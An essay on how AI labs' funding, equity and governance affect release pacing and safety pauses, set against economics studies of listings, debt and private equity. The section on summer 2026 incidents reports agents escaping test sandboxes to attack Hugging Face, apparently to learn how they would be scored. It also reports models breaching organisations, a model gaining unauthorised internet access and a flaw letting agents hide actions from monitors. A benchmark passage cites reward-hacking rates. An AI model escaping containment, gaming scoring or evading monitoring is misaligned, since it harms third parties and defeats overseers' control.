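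Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected competitive pressure to lead to shortcuts. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which drew on The Wall Street Journal, he considered Anthropic's safety work sincere but thought no company could build AGI responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown. He was one of the first people to leave Anthropic over safety. A safety researcher had left earlier in the year to write poetry, warning that the world was in danger.

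The small number of such departures could mean that most employees are satisfied, or that they would lose too much by leaving. Some employees criticize their company publicly but stay. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

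In July 2026, two months before Coxon left, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A 2024 letter had only 13 signatories, and current OpenAI staff would not sign it openly. Equity clearly did not prevent collective dissent in 2026. But employees do not lose unvested shares by signing a letter, as they do by resigning, and a company would find it hard to punish so many people at once. The letter is therefore better evidence of what staff were willing to say than of how much money they would give up.

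### What Anthropic's staff could sell

Anthropic let staff sell some shares well before its IPO. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes the 2025 buyback, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* covers the larger tender offer in 2026. The terms became more generous as the company grew.

| Sale | Length of service required | Limit or amount | Price |
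|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 buyback | Two years | 20% of a person's shares, up to $2 million | Valuation of $61.5 billion |
| April 2026 tender offer | One year | $4.66 billion in total | $25.91 a share |
| First day of trading, 19 November 2026 | None reported | 10% of a person's holding | Market price, after an $83 offer |
| After the results for 2026 | None reported | A further 35% | Market price |

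Many employees chose not to sell their shares in April, so some investors could spend only a fraction of the money they had set aside, SightsIn Plus reported. Employees who waited until November were offered more than three times the price. People who expect gains like that have a strong reason to stay, and holding their shares leaves more of their wealth dependent on the next release.

On the first day of trading, employees, former employees and directors other than the founders could sell up to 316 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. These shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price. The limit does not show how many people sold. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported that investors worried about heavy selling when the shares fell before the market opened the next morning. But AI shares were falling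 worldwide that day.

After the first two opportunities, most employees can sell only through a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An employee who learns in a meeting that a model has failed its safety tests therefore cannot rush to sell before the public finds out, and managers can speak more openly to staff about problems. But employees cannot avoid the fall in the share price if Anthropic postpones the model, so they still have a reason to hope it won't.

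### Pledges to give shares away

The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares are voluntary and revocable, according to IBTimes UK. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each founder can sell or donate 98% of the shares they held at the IPO before losing their vote in Founder LLC.

Fortune (2026) reported that other employees have pledged shares to charity that could be worth billions of dollars, and that Anthropic will match their gifts. The company reportedly matched early recruits' gifts three to one, on up to half of their equity. For people who joined from 2025, it reduced the match to one to one, on up to a quarter. With $10 million of shares, an early employee could give $5 million and direct a total of $20 million to charity, while a later recruit could give $2.5 million and direct a total of $5 million.

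Like the founders, employees who pledge shares have less to gain personally from a higher price, but the price still matters to them. If it fell 10% before the early employee donated, the $5 million they kept would lose $500,000 in value, and the charities would receive $2 million less, assuming Anthropic matched the gift in shares. An employee who believed those charities were saving lives or making AI safer might mind the charities' loss more than their own. So generous employees can have an unselfish reason to want a profitable release soon.

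Dario Amodei has worried that large financial rewards could make it harder to retain people who care about the mission. Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety and its shares became worthless, according to Axios reporting cited by The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. The question may put off people who care only about money, but candidates who want the job can guess the answer the company wants.

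### Departures after the flotation

By early December 2026, Anthropic's shares had been trading for only a few weeks, too short a time to tell whether wealth would change who stayed. Inventors in other industries have often left after their companies went public. Most of Anthropic's staff could not yet sell the bulk of their shares, and many still had unvested shares. IBTimes UK reported that the company had $23.7 billion of stock awards left to record as an expense over an average of about two years. People who want to leave may wait for those shares to vest, so a low departure rate in the first year would not show that the listing had no effect.

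The 80% retention rate also does not describe the people who work at Anthropic now. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four-fifths of its September 2026 staff had joined in the previous 21 months. The first of those recruits will complete two years there in January 2027, and the most recent in autumn 2028.

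## Release decisions and training pauses compared

An employee who would lose shares by resigning can still slow a release by reporting a failed test to someone with the authority to act on it. Who has that authority depends on the company.

| Company | Main funder | Who can stop a release | Documented holds | Documented rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cloud companies, venture investors | Management; the Foundation's safety committee | GPT-2, GPT-4, GPT-6.1 Astra | ChatGPT, GPT-4o |
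| Anthropic | Cloud companies, venture investors, public shareholders since November 2026 | Management; the board, through directors whom founders and trustees choose | First Claude, Mythos Preview | None known |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits | Google's management, with advice from internal councils | Meena and LaMDA; Gemini 4 Argon, for up to two weeks | Bard; Gemini 2.5 Pro, before its model card |
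| Meta | Advertising profits | Zuckerberg and his managers | Muse agent, for five months | Chatbots that could flirt with minors |
| xAI | Private investors, then SpaceX | Musk | None known for safety | Grok 4, before its model card; image editing |
| Safe Superintelligence | Venture investors, Nvidia | Sutskever | Everything so far | None known |
| DeepSeek | A hedge fund, then outside investors | Liang | None known for safety | R1, before its safety results |

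The last column depends on whose files have become public. Lawsuits brought OpenAI's and Meta's internal messages into court. No comparable case has made Anthropic's files public, so "none known" is weak evidence that it never cut a test short.

Managers make the release decision at nearly every company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says it is unclear which body at Google could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule the internal group that advises on safety. It found no procedure at xAI for deciding on a release once a danger threshold is breached.

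### The pace at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. The table counts the numbered flagship models that each company released to the public after those two. It leaves out Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, and smaller models such as Anthropic's Sonnet line.

| Period | OpenAI | Average gap | Anthropic | Average gap |
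|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex | 61 days | Opus 4.5, 4.6 | 92 days |
| February to early September 2026 | GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6, GPT-6 Astra | 53 days | Opus 4.7, 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 | 42 days |
| September to mid-November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 days | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | About 40 days |
| Whole period | 8 models | 58 days | 9 models | About 52 days |

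The last Anthropic figures are approximate because Fable 5.2's release date is inferred from Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, which described the model as recent on 19 November. Some of these models were small updates, so the table measures how often each company decided to release a flagship model rather than how much its technology improved.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both came out on 5 February 2026. The shared date could easily be a coincidence rather than the result of a race. If both companies had picked weekdays at random for all the releases in the table, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one pair fell on the same day.

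The similar average release intervals are better evidence. OpenAI answered to a nonprofit and Anthropic partly to a trust, yet each made a flagship release roughly every eight weeks, so their governance evidently did not set the ordinary pace. Governance might still matter for a rare dangerous model, since trustees have little reason to object to a modest update. Funding could still have influenced the pace, because the two companies raised money from the same kinds of investor, and Microsoft and Nvidia invested in both.

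OpenAI's 75-day gap in the autumn comes from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. If the model had gone on sale in October as planned, OpenAI's average gap for the period would have been about 38 days, close to Anthropic's.

### Two independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. Its staff collected public documents and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each of 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score, where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

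| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |

The institute also gave the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each and ranked Mistral last. It did not rate Safe Superintelligence.

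Google DeepMind, which has a rich parent company, scored close to two companies that depend on investors. The three companies in the table that are each controlled by one man scored lowest. This result is partly circular, because one governance indicator gives credit for legal commitments to put safety before profit, and companies controlled by a single founder seldom have any. But the six companies rank in the same order on the five domains other than governance.

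A more serious objection is that the index rewards disclosure. The institute acknowledges that companies control what outsiders see, which makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice. A developer that tested its models thoroughly in secret could score below one that published mediocre tests. One indicator is whether a company answered the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that xAI and DeepSeek did not. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which shows whether the company shares the institute's view of the risk but not how carefully it tests a model.

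Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* advises companies choosing an AI supplier to use the scores to judge its governance rather than the safety of a particular product. A defender of the index could reply that disclosure is also a safety practice, because outsiders can challenge only the tests a company publishes. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before that summer's security incidents.

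Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, measures how models behave. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of its results. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task.

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
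| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google did much better on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to read. Attackers given fifteen tries compromised Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, the best result of any model. The two results involve different dangers and different products, since Argon is Google's flagship and Flash is a cheaper line. But both models come from one developer with one source of money, so funding cannot explain a gap that wide.

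The tracker avoids the disclosure problem but has a conflict of interest. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs the OpenAI committee that can stop a release, and an OpenAI model came first on reward hacking. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Benchmarks also don't measure what happens inside a company before release, where the incidents of summer 2026 took place.

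### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they left the controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would be scored.

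Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Wall Street Journal's September report on Google also involved three companies. No similar breach by Meta's models is publicly known, although employees found that its Muse agent had exposed private data.

OpenAI stopped the most work. Right after the July attack, it paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. For two weeks, it also stopped training its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and added monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs and work on customers' products continued. Heath's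 *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company moved resources towards safety.

On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found several, which OpenAI says it closed.

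OpenAI judged for itself when its systems were safe enough to restart training. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

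| Company | What it stopped | For how long | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Some research runs and the training of models meant for release | Two weeks for most of the training, longer for the largest run | Hugging Face disclosed the attack after three days; OpenAI announced its training pause on 18 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Within five days of the incident; of the restart, after 22 days |
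| Anthropic | External hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Three to four months after the earliest breach |
| Google | No training, as far as is known | Not applicable | Through a press report |
| Meta | No training, as far as is known; it had already delayed Muse | Five months for Muse | A week after the Muse launch |

None of the companies has put a figure on the cost. OpenAI wrote only of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Information forecast that OpenAI would use up $45 billion in 2026. Eleven days at that rate comes to about $1.4 billion, roughly 1% of what OpenAI had on its balance sheet. That is a rough ceiling on the cash OpenAI lost in September, and the real loss was probably smaller, since the rest of the company kept working and customers kept paying. Losing its lead over Anthropic could have cost OpenAI more, but nobody has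 measured that.

OpenAI waited three weeks before announcing on 23 October that it had restarted training, so the public had reason to think during that time that its most capable models were still on hold. Anthropic took months to reveal its earliest breach, though it may not have noticed at the time that its models had reached real systems. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

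### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One of his two main arguments was the Hugging Face attack, and the other was that AI had begun to help build its successors. He warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might take lasting control of networks of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models became that capable could greatly reduce the risk.

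He proposed that each developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees to check whether the developer followed its own safety rules during training as well as before release. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his warning that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

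Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and later confirmed in its prospectus that it would not slow down alone. The delay model shows why a company might refuse to wait alone but agree to wait with its rivals. In the earlier example, a company waiting alone broke even only if it counted all the harm it prevented. If its rival waited too, the month's delay would prevent twice as much harm, an expected $1 billion. The company would also lose fewer customers, which might cut its cost from $500 million to $200 million. At that cost, it would break even if it counted just 20% of the harm.

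Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Limiting public access is much weaker than Amodei's proposal. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were still in testing.

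According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis also expressed support. But he had stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive a month earlier, so he could not commit Google to anything. Zuckerberg, the only one of the five who saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, pointed to the Muse delay as proof that companies could decide for themselves.

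OpenAI has since allowed what Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls "at least some form of embedded evaluators". It has also published figures on how well its underlying models predict text, and suggested that the industry use this measure to track and pace progress. This could help developers agree on a limit, but OpenAI has not set one for itself. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nine weeks after the essay.

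Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, but released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the ten weeks after Amodei's first essay. In a second essay, published in November, Amodei listed five elements he wanted in any AI law and steps Anthropic had taken without waiting for one. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice because of its circumstances.

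Google released Gemini 4 Argon widely a month after the essay and had added two more models by mid-November. Neither xAI nor Meta is known to have admitted evaluators on Amodei's terms, and xAI was training Grok 4.8 in November. Altman and Amodei, who depended most on investors, promised more than the others, possibly because their companies had reported the most serious incidents, or because a company that has to raise money and win business customers gains more from looking responsible. Alberto notes that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for Anthropic's listing.

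### The White House accord

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. But on 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the Associated Press reported. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the accord doesn't limit the pace of development. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

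The same promise has different effects at different companies. OpenAI already had a safety committee that could stop a release, so the accord added little there beyond the auditor. At Meta and xAI, a new board committee would answer to directors whom Zuckerberg or Musk can replace. An auditor could still report unwelcome findings to either founder, but the founder would decide how to respond.

The Super Intelligence Force, a government group that Trump set up after the accord, had held its first meeting by mid-October. It commissioned a report on the risks AI poses to cybersecurity, biosecurity and human control of models, and asked the official Emil Michael to set up ways of reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Mandatory reporting would do more than the accord to close the gaps in disclosure, because companies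 could no longer choose when to reveal a breach.

### Severity, capability, law and funding

The severity of the July attack largely explains why OpenAI stopped more work than its rivals. Severity explains less of the difference between Anthropic and Google. Each reportedly breached three organisations, yet Anthropic paused some training and evaluations while Google announced no pause. If secure funding led to caution, Google should have been the most willing to stop, because Alphabet could most easily afford it. But little is public about the Google incident, and it may have been less serious.

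Capability also mattered. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI linked its August changes both to the attack and to signs that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. The September incident was much smaller, but OpenAI still stopped training its most capable models. Limited internet access is more alarming when the model may be able to break into well-protected systems and a similar failure has just made headlines.

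No law is known to have required these training pauses, but government export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for nineteen days in June, longer than OpenAI's September pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Officials imposed both sets of restrictions because of what the models could do, and neither company's investors or trustees had a say in the decisions.

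Funding is a poor guide to which company paused. OpenAI halted training and shelved a flagship model while it was seeking about $30 billion from investors that autumn. Anthropic, by contrast, released models faster in the weeks before its listing than at any other time in the table, as one would expect if investors were pressing for growth. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, some of them citing competitors. The four include companies backed by venture capital, one funded by its parent's profits and one controlled by its founder, so competition explains the retreat better than any one kind of funding.

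Funding may have had more influence on which activities the companies paused. OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training and evaluations, which cost money, and kept selling their existing models. Both still had large computing bills during the pauses, and neither had a parent company to cover them if sales stopped.

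## Evidence from other industries

Seven AI developers are too few to separate the effect of funding from the effects of leaders, rivals and luck. Economists have studied similar questions in industries with hundreds or thousands of companies. They counted patents, injuries, accidents and deaths. Where they could, they looked for cases in which a company's finances changed for reasons unrelated to how careful it was.

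### Listing on the stock market

Companies that go public differ in many ways from those that stay private, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of going public. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) therefore compares companies that completed a listing with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Many withdrew because the Nasdaq index fell soon after they filed. A fall in the whole market has little to do with one company's research, so Bernstein could treat it as an almost random influence on which companies went public.

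The average quality of a company's patents, measured by how often other patents cited them, fell by about 40% in the five years after it went public, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business summary (2013) of Bernstein's research. Bernstein's 2011 draft had put the fall at 50%. Companies that stayed private showed no such decline. Skilled inventors left the newly public companies, and those who remained became less productive, but the companies also hired new people and bought inventions from elsewhere.

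The main weakness of this evidence for AI is that patent citations are a poor proxy for safety. The dot-com collapse also strongly influenced the sample, since almost a third of the listings that companies abandoned between 1985 and 2003 date from 2000. A later difference between Anthropic, which listed in 2026, and OpenAI, which postponed, would not isolate the effect of listing, though the two may look like one of Bernstein's pairs. OpenAI's managers chose to wait, partly because of the price they wanted.

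In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2022) studied safety in American coal mines that passed from private to listed owners. In theory, safety could improve or worsen, because a listed owner can raise money for it more easily but may also push harder for output. Safety got worse under listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. It also worsened mainly where shareholders probably found it hard to see what managers were doing, and where the previous private owner had strong local ties. The study covers only one industry, and a new owner may change a mine in ways unrelated to the stock market.

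### Profits, forecasts and debt

Airlines are a closer parallel to AI companies than mines are, because an airline's mistakes can kill its customers. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each year's accident rate with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, and allowed for differences such as flight length and foreign routes. When an airline's margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its expected accident rate fell by 7.4%. At early-1980s rates, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

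Rose found a stronger effect when she compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years, so differences in management between airlines probably don't explain the link between profits and safety. But her basic estimate is imprecise, with the usual margin of error running from about 14% fewer accidents to no effect. Profit had no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines. Rose suggested that they found it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US safety regulator, supervised them more closely.

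A profitable company can also be under pressure if investors expect slightly more than it is about to earn. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates were about 12% higher at the companies that met or just beat forecasts (Caskey and Ozel, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). More injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with cuts to discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision.

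The difference was smaller in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record could put at risk. This fits the idea that managers take more care when injuries are expensive. But a company rushing to fill orders might injure more workers regardless of what analysts forecast, so the comparison does not prove that the forecasts caused the injuries.

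Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from individual workplaces to the finances of 2,251 listed companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt as a share of its assets rose by about 22 percentage points, the injury rate at its workplaces the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Cohn and Wardlaw warn that this is not strong evidence that debt causes injuries, because companies choose how much to borrow, so they also studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow and not others'.

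| Event | Affected workplaces | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those of companies with profits to bring home | 8.7% fewer | Affected companies may have differed in ways the data do not show |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Those of companies with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
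| Oil price changes, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 19 affected companies |

These estimates are for a change in annual cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets, roughly three times the change that the tax holiday or the credit crisis caused. For the tax holiday, Cohn and Wardlaw measured a fall in injuries of about 2.4% and scaled it up. The case for a causal effect is still fairly good, because the events affected different companies and all three results are in the same direction.

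Lenders may add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that broke a condition of their loans, which gives lenders more say over the business. Safety for ordinary employees got worse afterwards, which the paper attributes to lenders' demands for cost cuts.

However, more money does not always improve safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* uses changes in world commodity prices to study American metal mines. A higher price gives a mine more cash to spend on safety, but it also makes lost production more expensive. Injuries and safety violations rose substantially when prices rose, but injuries fell when a mine received more cash without a stronger reason to produce.

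### Private equity owners

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to Medicare patients when such firms bought American nursing homes. It found that private equity ownership increased mortality by 11% (for example, from 100 deaths per 1,000 patients to 111). Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated the increase at 10%, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

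Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) reports that most nursing homes in the data were already run for profit, so the researchers could compare private equity with other for-profit owners. An ordinary profit motive therefore cannot explain the result. The main difficulty is that private equity homes admitted healthier patients, so a simple count of deaths would hide some of the harm. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the 11% applies only to patients whose choice of home their method could explain. Gupta and colleagues describe "nuanced effects, with adverse outcomes for a subset of patients".

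Factory and shop workers fared better under private equity. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared workplaces of listed American companies bought out between 1997 and 2007 with others of similar size in the same industry. Annual injuries per employee fell by between 11.1% and 15.0% from the four years before a buyout to the four years after it. Government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, so the fall was probably not just due to companies reporting fewer of their injuries. The study's main weakness is that private equity firms may choose companies that were about to improve anyway.

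The two results may differ because an owner gains more from preventing workplace injuries than from preventing nursing-home deaths. Fewer injuries mean fewer fines and less lost working time. Cohn and colleagues also found that companies whose injury rates had fallen further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is typically the most profitable way for an owner to sell. Nursing-home patients often cannot judge the quality of their care, and the government pays much of the bill, so an owner can cut staff without losing much income.

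The effect may also depend on who owned the company before the buyout. Injuries did not fall after buyouts of companies that were already private, although that sample was small. They fell most at listed companies that many analysts had followed or that had many short-term shareholders. A former private equity executive told the researchers that new owners sometimes planned for earnings to drop for two years, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Some of the improvement may therefore have come from leaving the stock market, but the researchers call this explanation speculative. Injuries also fell less when a buyout involved more debt, though this estimate was less precise.

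### Public benefit corporations

None of these studies tests whether becoming a PBC changes how a company behaves. Delaware created the form only in 2013, after most of the events in the data. Researchers comparing PBCs with ordinary companies today would also have to account for the founders' motives, because people who choose the status probably already care more about the public.

Several PBCs listed before Anthropic did, including the insurer Lemonade and the glasses retailer Warby Parker. They were already PBCs when their shares began trading, so nobody can compare their conduct as listed companies with and without the status. Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, offers a better comparison. It had been listed for more than seven years when its shareholders approved its conversion to a PBC in 2021, and its founder stayed in charge. The vote is evidence that investors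 will accept the status, but not that Veeva has since given up any profit for the public's benefit.

AI companies add only a little evidence about the effect of being a public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic, a PBC, refused the Pentagon's terms, but Google and Meta, which are not PBCs, have held back products.

Gilje and Wittry's study of coal mines gives some indirect support to the idea behind the PBC. If safety suffered most at mines sold by private owners with local ties, those ties had probably protected the miners. Founders can write a similar concern for safety into a PBC's charter in the hope that it will outlast them. But new owners who don't share that concern may be able to ignore it, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the charter.

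### How far the findings apply to AI

OpenAI and Anthropic owe fixed payments for computing, which work much like the debt Cohn and Wardlaw studied. In a bad year, these payments would leave less money for everything else, including tests. Both companies had ample cash in the autumn of 2026, so for now they may be more like the largest airlines in Rose's study, whose accident rates did not clearly depend on profit. That comparison is less reassuring if FAA oversight explains Rose's result, because no regulator supervises AI developers as closely.

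Anthropic probably also favors short-term results, since its staff stand to lose money if it misses a forecast. Managers can shorten a model's tests just before a deadline as easily as a factory can postpone safety training, and the consequences may appear much later or never. Outsiders could check for this by comparing Anthropic's testing times for models released near the end of a quarter with those for its other models.

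The pressure may have more effect in AI because developers bear less of the harm. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that each workplace injury cost a company about $99,000 through higher wages, lost working time and insurance, though they advised treating the figure with caution. Workers can demand more pay for a dangerous job, but people who never use an AI system cannot charge its developer for the risk. In the delay model, the developer therefore counts a smaller share of the harm and stops testing sooner. Nursing homes are a better comparison because their patients also had little power to make poor care expensive for the homes.

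However, none of these studies can provide a numerical estimate for AI. Rose's data covered 726 airline-years and about 980 accidents, yet her basic estimate was barely statistically significant. Observing seven AI developers for five years would provide only 35 company-years of data, hopefully with no catastrophes. AI could also cause harm on a different scale. A factory manager who cuts training too far can reverse the decision when injuries rise, but an AI developer might not be able to correct its mistake after a catastrophe.

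To partly make up for the small number of accidents, Rose also counted incidents, hazardous events that caused no serious injury or damage, which were almost thirty times as common. However, her largest airlines reported more incidents after profitable years, and she noted that safety-conscious airlines might report a higher fraction of theirs. AI researchers could likewise count security breaches like the one at Hugging Face, but the developer that discloses the most incidents may be the most open rather than the most dangerous.

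AI companies are also growing much faster than most of the companies in these studies. The closest match is metal mines during a price boom. Extra cash made mines safer, but high metal prices made them more dangerous, and the pressure to produce usually outweighed the benefit of having more to spend. The money from Anthropic's flotation is like the extra cash, and demand for its models is like the high prices. If AI follows the same pattern, a developer could be least willing to wait when it has the most money.

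AI researchers can also change jobs far more easily than most miners or factory workers. They could use that freedom to make managers more careful, as unions appear to have done in Caskey and Ozel's data, but OpenAI's staff used it in 2023 to bring back their chief executive. The inventors in Bernstein's study, who left after their companies went public, are probably a better guide to what Anthropic's researchers might do once they can sell their shares. Bernstein found that public companies could hire replacements, but a new recruit may not know why a predecessor insisted on a particular safety test.
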